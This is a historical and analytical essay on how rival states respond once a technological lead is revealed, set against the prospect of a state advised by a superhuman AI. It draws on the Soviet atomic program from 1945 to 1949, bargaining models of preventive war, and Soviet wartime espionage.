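# How rivals respond when a technological lead becomes known, from Hiroshima to AI

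## What a rival can do once a technological lead is known

When one state acquires a powerful technology that others lack, the others have to decide how to respond. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and in 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik. Each time, the other superpower found out and acted. Historians can follow those decisions in some detail, and political scientists have a theory of when such discoveries end in war. This history and theory now bear on artificial intelligence. A government might watch another state win one negotiation after another and anticipate its moves in every crisis, then learn that the state's leaders have been taking advice from an AI system far better than any human expert. It would then face the same decision about how to respond.

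The holder is the state that has the new technology, and a rival is a state that lacks it and fears what the holder may do with it. Revelation is the moment when a rival's leaders become convinced that the holder has the technology, whether through use, announcement, detection or spying. They can be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), contributor Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception and argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about a technology. A government that wrongly believes its neighbor has a superhuman AI advisor will act much as it would if the advisor existed.

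An AI advisor is an AI system that answers questions and gives advice far better than human experts can, but takes no action itself. It is close to the "Oracle AI" described in *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which acts in the world only by answering questions. A rival still has reason to worry, because the people who get the answers can act on them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes access to an oracle as a potentially powerful resource, though advice can change the outcome it is about. (If the advisor forecasts that a rival will back down and its holder pushes harder as a result, the rival may refuse.) The same paper notes that one working oracle is evidence that more than one can exist. Learning that an advisor exists is therefore valuable to a rival, because it shows that one can be built.

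An AI advisor is also hard to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, adds that satellite images can be used to estimate a data center's capacity but reveal little about the algorithms running inside. Moscow knew after Hiroshima that the bomb worked, but intelligence analysts could argue for a long time about whether a rival has an AI advisor.

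### The possible responses

A rival has six broad ways to respond, and it can use several at once.

- Crash program: a state effort to build the technology fast, with priority over other uses of money, materials and people. Stalin ordered one in August 1945, after Hiroshima.
- Espionage: stealing the technology or the knowledge behind it. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb. For AI the prize would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run it.
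- Denial: making the holder's advantage less useful without acquiring it. In 1927 the Soviet Union changed its diplomatic codes after British ministers read its telegrams out in Parliament.
- Alliance or bargaining: getting help from friends, or terms from the holder. Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), gives an example of what happens when this fails. After Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955, Israel could not get arms from France or the United States, and its leaders' incentive to attack grew.
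- Sabotage: damaging the holder's program covertly, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. The proposed deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of it.
- Preventive attack: using force before the balance shifts further. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because it feared what Russia could send east once the Trans-Siberian railway was complete.

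A rival can also do little, which is more common than the list suggests. Levy's examples are Britain, which let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States, which did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb.

The closest thing to an experiment on how officials would choose among these responses is an exercise that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential* and ran six times at the research organization RAND. Participants played advisors to the American president. They first read intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Later they learned that an American company said it had already built AGI. Participants who worried most about falling behind China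 wanted to speed up American work or counter the Chinese program. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who believed more strongly in a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice, even when it meant bypassing normal government procedure. These results are suggestive, but the Chinese program in the scenario was a plan, and the players never faced a rival that was already using a working system against them.

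### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is launched to stop a later shift in power, when no enemy attack is imminent. A preemptive attack is launched because the attacker believes the enemy is about to attack. In Levy's account, leaders who preempt do not want war but think they have no choice, while leaders who act preventively want a war soon because they expect a worse one later.

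Preemption and prevention are often confused. The foreword to a monograph by Colin Gray says that officials and many analysts confuse preemption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is highly controversial. The LessWrong essay makes the same mistake when it discusses a "pre-emptive war" to keep another state from reaching superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. That war would be preventive, because nobody in the scenario is about to be attacked.

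A rival may attack the holder of a lead to stop the lead from growing, or the holder may attack a rival to stop it from catching up. The best-known strikes on nuclear programs, Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, are of the second kind, since Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then. They are therefore weak evidence that a state without a technology would attack one that has it. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash judged the probability of war to be low overall, but they similarly thought an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI was relatively more likely than an attack to prevent one.

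### Why the two sides may fail to strike a bargain

War is destructive, so there should always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. But when a rival fears a holder's growing strength, the holder may be unable to make a promise the rival would believe. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes this as a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to avoid a preventive war by promising Austria restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth proposing because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy anyway once Russia's army had grown.

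A small model shows when the problem leads to war. In it, a declining state (for now, the rival) and a rising state (for now, the holder) are dividing something worth 1 today, such as influence over a region. The future is worth W in total, so W = 9 means that it counts nine times as much as today. If they fight, the winner takes everything, today and afterwards. The declining state would win with probability p1 today and p2 later. War reduces the declining state's payoff by C_D and the rising state's by C_R, in the same units.

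Fighting today gives the declining state, on average, p1(1 + W) − C_D.

Now the peace offer. Today the rising state can give up everything, which is worth 1. What it can credibly promise for later is limited, because by then it could fight on better odds, and a war would be worth (1 − p2)W − C_R to it. It will not keep a promise that leaves it with less than that. The rest of the future, p2W + C_R, can go to the declining state. So the best credible offer is worth 1 + p2W + C_R, and war now beats it when

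W(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + C_D + C_R.

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting, which is the drop in its chance of winning multiplied by the weight placed on the future. The right side is what peace saves, which is the share of today's value that the declining state would expect to lose by fighting, plus both sides' costs of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives the general version, in which bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides can share by not fighting.

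Suppose p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.2, W = 9 and both costs are 0.5. The left side is 3.6 and the right side is 1.4, so the state attacks. War is worth 5.5 to it, and the best peace offer is worth 3.3. If C_D is instead 4, because the holder can hit back hard, the right side becomes 4.9, and the state does not attack if it gets the best offer.

The result depends heavily on that "if". In Fearon's own model, the rising state is less generous. It makes the demands in every period, and later it pushes the declining state until that state only barely prefers giving in to fighting. If C_D stays at 4 under that rule, a later war would be worth 0.2 × 9 − 4 = −2.2 to the declining state, so it would hand over everything to avoid one. Peace is then worth at most 1, the value of today, while war now is worth 2. The declining state attacks after all, and would keep preferring war until its costs passed 5, because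 a high cost of war discourages it from fighting today but also ruins its bargaining position later.

In Fearon's account, a declining state can attack even when it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. This account fits an AI advisor well, since a state with one might get the better of every treaty, trade deal and border dispute without going to war.

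Preemptive war has the same structure over a shorter time. If striking first makes a state much more likely to win, each day it spends negotiating gives its rival a chance to strike first. Powell shows that this amounts to a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that fear of a first strike often causes wars by itself. European leaders had lived in peace for years with the same weapons they had in 1914.

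The inequality rests on strong assumptions. Each state is a single rational, risk-neutral actor. Both know the odds of winning and the costs of war, and the costs count the same whether war comes now or later. The power shift is certain unless someone fights. No outside power enforces agreements, and a war settles the matter for good. With AI, it seems especially doubtful that both sides would know the odds, and Fearon treats hidden information about strength as a separate cause of war. It is also doubtful that a war would settle the matter for good. Levy notes that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years, and bombing a data center would leave the researchers' knowledge mostly intact.

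p2 is also fixed in the model, but most of the other responses are attempts to change it. If espionage raised p2 from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first example, the left side would fall to 0.9, below 1.4, and the reason to attack would be gone. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying could make any AI lead short-lived. The holder of the lead can also narrow the gap. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. He gives the example of the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let others gain some too. Sharing access to an advisor might be a modern equivalent, if the rival believed it was getting the same advice.

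Estimates of the size of the shift differ. The LessWrong essay puts the chance above 50% that a state which alone builds superintelligence would then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. No outside power could then punish it for breaking an earlier promise, and p2 would be close to zero. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues thirty years after his original article, expects a much smaller shift. He thinks even AGI could not reliably disarm a nuclear-armed state, which can use decoys, randomize its procedures and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival keeps the means to protect its survival whatever advice the holder gets, and has less reason to gamble on a war now.

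History only partly supports the model. Levy can think of no war in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, and Fearon says that in 1914 this motive probably made Berlin more willing to risk war without causing the war by itself. The inequality identifies when the pressure to attack is high, but treating it as a forecast would misread both Levy and Fearon.

 It does not predict that an attack will follow.

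### What the historical record leaves out

The best-documented revelations since 1945 are Hiroshima, Sputnik and the discovery of other states' nuclear programs. Code-breaking has older cases, from 1923 on. It is the closest parallel to an AI advisor because the advantage is knowledge and can vanish once the other side learns its codes have been broken and changes them.

In all of these cases, somebody found out about the lead. If a rival never learned of a lead, it had no response to record, and historians may not know the lead existed. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often rivals learn of a lead, and how soon. The record is probably least complete for the advantages most like an AI advisor. In 1904, according to Fearon, Japan had a far more accurate picture of the coming war than Russia did. Showing Russia how it planned to win might have persuaded Russia to compromise,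 but it would also have made winning harder, so Japan kept quiet. A government with an AI advisor would have similar reasons for silence.

The known cases also overrepresent responses that are easy to detect. A crash program leaves budgets and factories behind, and an air strike leaves a crater, but a rival that quietly changes its codes or runs a spy who is never caught may leave no trace. Counting how many known rivals chose each response would therefore be a poor way to predict what the next one will do. Records of what leaders believed at the time, and why they rejected other options, are better evidence.

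## The Soviet bomb program after Hiroshima, 1945–1949

Stalin knew about the American atomic bomb project long before the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Soviet agents had reported on British and American work since 1941, and in the summer of 1945 they told Moscow to expect the test of a plutonium device on July 10. The test took place on July 16. Yet at the time of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union's own project was still little more than a laboratory and some mines. Two weeks later it was the state's highest priority. The intelligence reports had left room for doubt that the weapon would work, but after Hiroshima nobody in Moscow could doubt it.

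### The wartime laboratory

In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing papers on uranium fission. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union do the same. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study for the US Air Force Academy, the former Soviet economist Shamberg (2001) thinks the letter mattered less than the reports from Soviet agents.

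Moscow was slow to use those reports too. In October 1941 it received a secret British study concluding that a bomb was feasible within two or three years, but did nothing. The historian David Holloway gives two reasons in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018): the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation.

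On September 28, 1942, Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to take up uranium research again and to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The order, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), provides for laboratory equipment and small samples of uranium-235, and sets no date for a weapon. (The title is a slip. The committee was the Soviet one in Moscow.)

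Early in 1943 the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of the Soviet bomb program at a new institute called Laboratory No. 2. By April 1944 it had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Uranium was even scarcer. Shamberg writes that in April 1945, 565 people worked at the Soviet uranium mines, and donkeys and the occasional camel carried the ore down mountain paths in the Pamirs. The next month Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand the project and add about 400 people to the laboratory, including support staff.

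### August 1945

At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants later recalled Stalin saying in private that the Soviet Union would have to speed up its own project. But Stalin kept August 10 as the date for attacking Japan, although if Japan surrendered first, the Soviet Union could lose the territory and rights its allies had promised it for joining the war. He moved the attack forward by 48 hours only after Hiroshima.

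On August 20 Stalin signed decree GKO-9887, which created a Special Committee to run all work on atomic energy. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, lists nine members, with Beria as chairman. Georgy Malenkov, a party secretary, had overseen combat aircraft production during the war. Nikolai Voznesensky headed the state planning agency, Boris Vannikov was the commissar for munitions, and Mikhail Pervukhin was a deputy head of government. Avraami Zavenyagin and V. A. Makhnev came from Beria's own ministry. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were the only scientists.

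The committee's powers covered everything from geological surveys to the finished bomb, including uranium deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. Under it, a new First Main Directorate, headed by Vannikov, was to run the laboratories and factories. The committee had ten days to propose which existing institutes and plants the directorate should take over. It also decided how much money, labor and material the directorate needed, and the planners had to put those amounts into the state plan. No other organization could interfere with the directorate or ask what it was doing without special permission from the State Defense Committee, which Stalin chaired. A final clause put Beria in control of all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs.

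Kapitsa soon complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but couldn't read the score. He left the committee in December and lost his institute the following August, though he stayed out of prison.

### Did Hiroshima cause the program?

According to the publisher's summary of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history, Stalin launched a crash program only after Hiroshima had shown that the bomb could be built. A smaller project had existed since 1942. *Soviet Nuclear Espionage in the USA during World War II*, a journal article, similarly states that the bombing compelled Moscow to step up research already under way. Historians disagree more about how far the project would have grown without the bombing and about who was pushing it.

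Some accounts put the turning point in July. According to a summary by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which quotes a Soviet remark about the need to "hurry things up", the program accelerated at once, before Stalin's all-out effort began in August. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of Holloway's book, writes that Stalin grasped the weapon's significance with the American test in New Mexico. The timing is possible, but much of the evidence for it comes from memoirs that record what Stalin said he would do. There was certainly little hurry before the test. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing Holloway's research, reports that Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were well informed about the American project and still felt no urgency.

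Another objection is that Holloway gives Stalin too much credit. A scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, points out that Beria directed atomic espionage from the start of the war and was the first to alert Stalin to the American and British plans, in early 1942. The project did pick up speed once Beria took it over in late 1944. His ministry received the uranium mines that December, and Combine No. 6, a large new mining enterprise in Central Asia, followed in May 1945.

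The effect of the war's end is harder to separate from that of Hiroshima, because peace freed people and factories at almost the same time as the bombing. Some of the growth would surely have come with peace. But Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 people in the month Germany surrendered, when they knew as much about the American project as anyone in Moscow. If peace and good intelligence had been enough to start a crash program, they would probably have asked for many more. The evidence therefore favors the view that Hiroshima changed the size and priority of an existing program.

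At the other extreme, A. M. Petrosyants, a veteran of the project, wrote in 1995 that the Soviet Union could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years if Germany had not invaded in 1941. Shamberg rejects this because, before the war, most Soviet physicists thought practical uses of atomic energy were at least 15 to 20 years away.

In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that the Soviet leaders also saw the bombing of Hiroshima as directed against them.

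### Stalin's instructions and the design bureau

Kurchatov met Stalin, Molotov and Beria for about an hour on the evening of January 25, 1946, and took notes. Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale", not to look for cheap ways of doing things, and to use German people, equipment and factories as fully as possible. Stalin also wanted scientists to live better, with dachas and cars for several thousand of them.

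Two English translations of Kurchatov's 1946 notes disagree about whether Stalin wanted the work done quickly. *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov, lead scientist* (Kurchatov, 1946) says that he wanted it done quickly and in a crude, basic way. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov* (Kurchatov, 1946) quotes him as saying that it is *not* necessary to work quickly. The first version is almost certainly right, because it includes Stalin's remark that all great inventions, such as the steam locomotive, start out crude, while the second has a gap just before the disputed words.

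In April 1946 the government created a design bureau for the bomb, KB-11, at Sarov, a remote monastery town about 400 kilometers from Moscow. Yuli Khariton was its chief designer. On June 21 Stalin signed its work plan, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946). KB-11 was to develop two versions of a "jet engine", code for the bomb. RDS-1 would match the American plutonium bomb, and RDS-2 the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. RDS-1 was due for testing on the ground by January 1, 1948, and RDS-2 by June 1. Air-dropped versions were to follow by March 1948 and January 1949.

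Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied, because they were under pressure to be quick. In an article that Shamberg quotes, Khariton and a co-author add that the decision came only after specialists at KB-11 had confirmed, through many experiments and calculations, that the information was authentic. Soviet physicists had their own design, which was about half as heavy and twice as powerful as the copy, but they slowed their work on it and tested it only in 1951.

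### Finding uranium

Even with a design, the Soviet Union had almost no material for a bomb. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of uranium for an experimental reactor and another 150 tons for a reactor that could make plutonium in quantity. According to Holloway, nobody knew in August 1945 where this uranium would come from.

The United States also practiced denial, trying to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, bought up uranium abroad and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's supply of uranium and thorium. At the end of the war, American troops had also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was to become part of the Soviet occupation zone.

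It didn't work for long. A Soviet team that included Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated the uranium saved a year on the experimental reactor. In 1946 Soviet geologists found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, mountains inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Shamberg's figures show how much the program came to depend on foreign ore.

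| Year | Uranium from Combine No. 6 in Central Asia (tons) | Uranium from Eastern Europe, including East Germany (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

The table's two columns are not quite comparable, and it may overstate the Central Asian mines' contribution. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, treats the 66 tons of 1947 as concentrate that contained only about 25 tons of metal. By either figure, the Soviet Union got most of its uranium from countries its army had occupied, an advantage few other rivals would have.

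About 200 German specialists also came to the Soviet Union at first, and about 300 were there by the end of 1948. Shamberg writes that Soviet officials offered them contracts. According to the National Security Archive, some volunteered, often to escape hunger, but special Soviet teams rounded up and deported many others. Most of the Germans worked on separating uranium isotopes and purifying uranium, and Soviet officials kept them away from bomb design. The most useful was probably Nikolaus Riehl, who helped a plant near Moscow learn to make pure uranium metal. He became a Hero of Socialist Labor, the highest Soviet civilian honor.

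### The first reactor and the plutonium plant

In natural uranium, fewer than one atom in a hundred is uranium-235. When one of these atoms splits, it releases neutrons. Graphite slows the neutrons, so some split more uranium-235 atoms and keep the reaction going. The far more common uranium-238 absorbs others and turns into plutonium-239, which chemists can separate for use in a bomb.

Kurchatov started the experimental reactor F-1 in Moscow on December 25, 1946. It held 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite. The graphite had to be so pure that the factory making it had to replace all its equipment. F-1 produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on the European continent. Beria came to watch and asked how he could be sure that the reactor was really running. Stalin ordered everyone to keep the reaction secret.

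F-1 could make only tiny amounts of plutonium. The Soviet Union needed an industrial plant to make enough for a bomb, and it began building one near Kyshtym in the Urals in 1946, before F-1 was complete. The plant, Combine No. 817, consisted of a reactor, a chemical works to extract the plutonium, and a metal works to shape it. Only about 0.01 percent of the uranium irradiated in the reactor became plutonium, or roughly 100 grams per ton. Shamberg puts the plutonium in one Soviet bomb at about 5 kilograms, which would have required some 50 tons of irradiated uranium.

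The industrial reactor reached full power on June 22, 1948, nearly six months after KB-11 was supposed to test its first bomb. In February the government had moved that deadline to March 1, 1949. The aluminum tubes that held the reactor's uranium and cooling water then corroded and leaked water into the graphite, and the operators shut the reactor down on January 20, 1949.

According to Medvedev, the safe course was to drop the uranium into the pool of water under the reactor and process whatever plutonium it contained. But this would have damaged many of the uranium blocks, and there was not enough fresh uranium for a second load. Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov decided to save the uranium instead. Over 39 days, workers lifted about 39,000 highly radioactive blocks out of the reactor and sorted them by hand. The plant's male staff and thousands of prisoners took part. Kurchatov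 went in himself and received a serious dose of radiation. Nobody knows how many prisoners fell ill, because they had no dosimeters.

The reactor was running again by the end of March. By early August the metal works had made the two plutonium hemispheres for the bomb, and at 7 a.m. on August 29, 1949, KB-11 exploded it on a tower in Kazakhstan. Beria and Kurchatov reported to Stalin that the explosion was equivalent to at least 10,000 tons of TNT. Beria was still suspicious, and asked a physicist who had watched the American tests at Bikini in 1946 whether this explosion looked the same.

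The uranium bomb took longer. In 1948 the uranium enrichment plant could reach only 75 percent uranium-235, but the bomb needed 94 percent. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb with enriched uranium until 1951.

### Workers, prisoners and cost

The best figure for the program's size is from 1951, two years after the test. More than 600,000 people were then working on it in some way, according to official figures that Holloway cites in the museum interview. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected for it or mined it in the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 worked in construction and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. Holloway estimates that the project had at most about 1,000 staff in early 1945.

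Many of these people had no choice. The New York Review of Books, drawing on Holloway's book, describes prison labor in the Central Asian mines and notes that very few of the prisoners went free. Kirkus Reviews writes of hundreds of thousands of prisoners across the program. Medvedev's counts from the archives are lower but incomplete. The camp at the plutonium plant held 20,376 prisoners at the end of 1947, and the one at Sarov held more than 10,000. The uranium enrichment plant had about 10,000 in August 1949, and Combine No. 6 had 7,210 in 1950. These counts, taken at different dates, add up to about 48,000. Medvedev also puts the number of German prisoners of war in the uranium mines in 1948 at close to 50,000.

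At the peak, about 45,000 people were building the plutonium plant. Shamberg believes that most were prisoners, but Medvedev's count makes that doubtful for 1947, and the total included many soldiers in construction units. Many of these soldiers had been prisoners of the Germans, and one recalled that their conditions were little better than those in the labor camp.

Shamberg takes many of his figures for the plants from Arkadii Kruglov, who worked in the Soviet nuclear industry for years. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of Kruglov's book, Holloway (2004) calls the book the first detailed account of how that industry began.

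The cost in money is much harder to establish, partly because Stalin's government didn't want the usual accounting to slow the work down. The 1945 decree put the spending under a heading called "Special Expenditures" and exempted the directorate from registering its staff with the financial authorities. The June 1946 resolution set aside 30 million rubles for the first buildings at KB-11 and advanced another 25 million for that spring and summer. It also allowed the builders to start without an approved design or cost estimate and to charge whatever they spent. These sums cover one site for a few months, so they are little help in estimating the cost of the whole program. The program also took resources away from food, housing and machinery in a country with 26 or 27 million war dead.

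### How long the Americans thought it would take

In the foreword to Shamberg's study, the Air Force economist Raymond Franck writes that the early American policy of containing the Soviet Union rested on the assumption that Moscow was about a decade from a usable bomb. In his view, the Soviet test came at least five years too early for comfort. According to the memoir of B. N. Chirkov, the first director of Combine No. 6, Stalin told him that the Americans expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 15 years to build a bomb and had based their strategy on that estimate.

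The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and nine days after the decree. This was almost 20 months behind the schedule of June 1946, and Kurchatov had at first hoped to finish in 1947. The United States, by contrast, had expected the program to take longer than it did.

Part of the American error was Groves's belief that uranium was rare. The Soviet government found enough by putting 300,000 people to work finding and mining it. American officials may also have underrated Soviet industry. In 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, and Soviet engineers used it when choosing their main method of enriching uranium. The engineers assumed that the Americans had released the report because they thought no one else could build the equipment.

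Soviet secrecy helped keep the American forecasts wrong. The government removed Sarov from maps and shipped prisoners who had finished their sentences at the atomic sites to remote mines in the Far East, so that they could not talk. By January 1952, Medvedev writes, more than 10,000 people from the atomic sites were working there under guard. Whether or not Stalin saw it that way, this concealment was strategically useful, because a country that expects to keep its monopoly for another decade has less reason to attack now. Some Americans were already talking about preventive war.

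### Holding out without a bomb

For four years the Soviet Union faced a power that could destroy its cities. Accounts differ on how dangerous Stalin thought this was. Shamberg writes that he feared blackmail and possibly an atomic attack. Holloway thinks Stalin did not expect war in the late 1940s, since the Americans were demobilizing and tired of fighting, and planned instead for a new world war in 20 or 30 years. Stalin's reported words to Chirkov fit Holloway's account better. Stalin said the Americans had only a few bombs and would need about five years to arm their air force with them, after which they would want to dictate terms. He was about right on the numbers. Shamberg puts the American stockpile at 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in 1948.

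On this reading, Stalin feared the kind of peace he would have to accept, as in Fearon's account of declining states. He responded by making no concessions to the American monopoly on the bomb. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. In private he accused Molotov of being too soft on the West and argued that if the Americans thought they could intimidate Moscow, they would keep doing it.

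The United States and the Soviet Union bargained little over the bomb itself. From Hiroshima until talks on international control opened at the United Nations in June 1946, they did not discuss what the weapon meant for them, except to arrange those talks. Holloway once agreed with the physicist Niels Bohr that telling Stalin about the bomb early might have led to cooperation, but he came to think Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He still thought more openness at Potsdam might have left less bitterness.

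The Soviet Union also spent heavily on radar, jet aircraft and rockets. Holloway attributes this spending mainly to lessons from the Second World War, in which Soviet forces had lagged in all three fields, so not all of it should be counted as a reaction to Hiroshima. Radar and jet fighters were, however, also the obvious defense against atomic bombs, which at that time had to be delivered by bomber. The Soviet army in eastern Germany would have been there without the bomb, but its presence meant that any American president considering using atomic weapons against Moscow had to take into account what that army might do to Western Europe.

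Stalin wanted to avoid war, but he was ready to raise tension to show that he could not be intimidated. The clearest case was the blockade of West Berlin, which began in 1948. It did not lead to war, but it helped bring about NATO, an American-led alliance against him.

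## Did spying increase? Soviet espionage from 1941 to 1985

When Stalin ordered the crash program in August 1945, his spies had already sent Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb. The most valuable atomic spying came before the revelation, and within three months of Hiroshima Moscow had told its officers to stop meeting their best American agents. This sequence does not fit the common belief that a revelation sets off a surge of spying.

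The evidence on timing comes mainly from *Yellow Notebook No.1* (Vassiliev, 2007), a translation of notes that a former KGB officer took from the agency's files in the 1990s. (The KGB, the Soviet security service, had other names in the 1940s.) The notes are selective and leave out most of the work of Soviet military intelligence, which ran its own agents, so they can't show how much spying there was in total.

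### What Moscow had before Hiroshima

The KGB began asking its officers abroad about a uranium bomb in late 1941. In April 1942 it sent New York seven questions about the separation of uranium-235, the bomb's casing and detonator, and German progress. In an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project, the historian John Earl Haynes describes an early message from Moscow that made the bomb a leading priority for the New York station.

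For a long time, Soviet intelligence got better information from London than from the United States. Broda, a refugee chemist at Cambridge, could read the American reports that Britain received under an exchange agreement. In 1944 a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent him the key to the library where the reports were kept, and Soviet officers copied the key for him. That November, Moscow was still complaining that most of what it knew about American work came from England.

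The Soviet Union then gained spies inside Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for Soviet military intelligence since 1941, moved there in August 1944. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, volunteered in October. The director of a Soviet film distributor's New York office sent him to a journalist at a Russian-language newspaper. Hall told the journalist that he didn't want the Soviet Union to face blackmail at a peace conference. David Greenglass, a machinist, joined through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. In Canada, the British physicist Alan Nunn May spied for Soviet military intelligence.

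| Spy | Before Hiroshima | August to October 1945 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Isotope separation (1944); bomb design and expected test date (June 1945) | More material on the bomb (September 19) | No contact until July 1947, then reports until April 1949 |
| Hall | Report on Los Alamos and the bomb (October 1944); a second report (spring 1945) | Postponed a July meeting to August 18 | Moscow suspended contact on October 27, 1945 |
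| Greenglass | Description of the laboratory; material on the bomb (June 1945) | More material (September 20) | Left the army in March 1946 and never got back into Los Alamos |
| Nunn May | Copies of research reports | Information on the July test and a uranium sample (reported to Moscow on August 9) | British police arrested him in March 1946 |

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Nunn May also reported how much nuclear material the Americans had at their two main production sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford.

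In July 1945 the New York station noted that the reports from Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, who all worked in the same laboratory, largely overlapped. Moscow could therefore check one against another, which mattered to Beria because he was so suspicious of planted information.

### New orders and unread papers

On August 7, the day after Hiroshima, Moscow asked its New York station whether it had heard anything about a test. On August 18 it expressed surprise at the station's complete silence. The station was silent partly because a courier was stuck in New Mexico, waiting for the meeting Hall had postponed. On August 28 Moscow complained that the station had produced no new leads on the bomb all year. This complaint was about recruiting, since the station had sent the bomb's design only two months earlier.

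That month Pavel Fitin, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his minister that the bomb should now be a top priority for intelligence work. An expansion plan, filed among papers from October 1945, called for new technical intelligence stations in San Francisco, Canada, France and Germany. The KGB would hire five physicists and chemists as officers and send 15 young scientists to study in England, the United States and France, where they would also work for intelligence. According to the plan, the KGB had done no work on the bomb on the American west coast since early 1944 because it had nobody suitable there.

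According to the plan, Kurchatov's laboratory held up to 3,000 pages of KGB material on the bomb and had barely used them. Fitin's department wanted Beria to get the papers sorted, translated and stripped of clues to their sources. Kurchatov had learned a great deal from stolen reports during the war, so "barely used" may be an exaggeration. Still, a laboratory with a few dozen scientists could make only limited use of thousands of pages in English. Hiroshima probably did more to get existing intelligence read than to produce new intelligence.

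### Shutting down the networks

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, walked out on the night of September 5 with more than 100 documents, some of which exposed Nunn May. On September 8 the KGB told New York and London to suspend meetings with important atomic agents for two or three months. It cited reliable information that counterintelligence in both countries was preparing to protect atomic research. The order does not mention Gouzenko, but in a later report the KGB blamed his defection for the shutdown in the United States.

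The order hurt Soviet spying in London. It covered "Tina", now known to have been Melita Norwood, a secretary at a British metals research association. In June her Soviet contacts had obtained more than 35 reports from her office, and they had planned to return in the autumn with keys to the safe. A decoded telegram in *Venona London KGB* (Wilson Center) shows that Moscow was still writing to London about her material on September 16.

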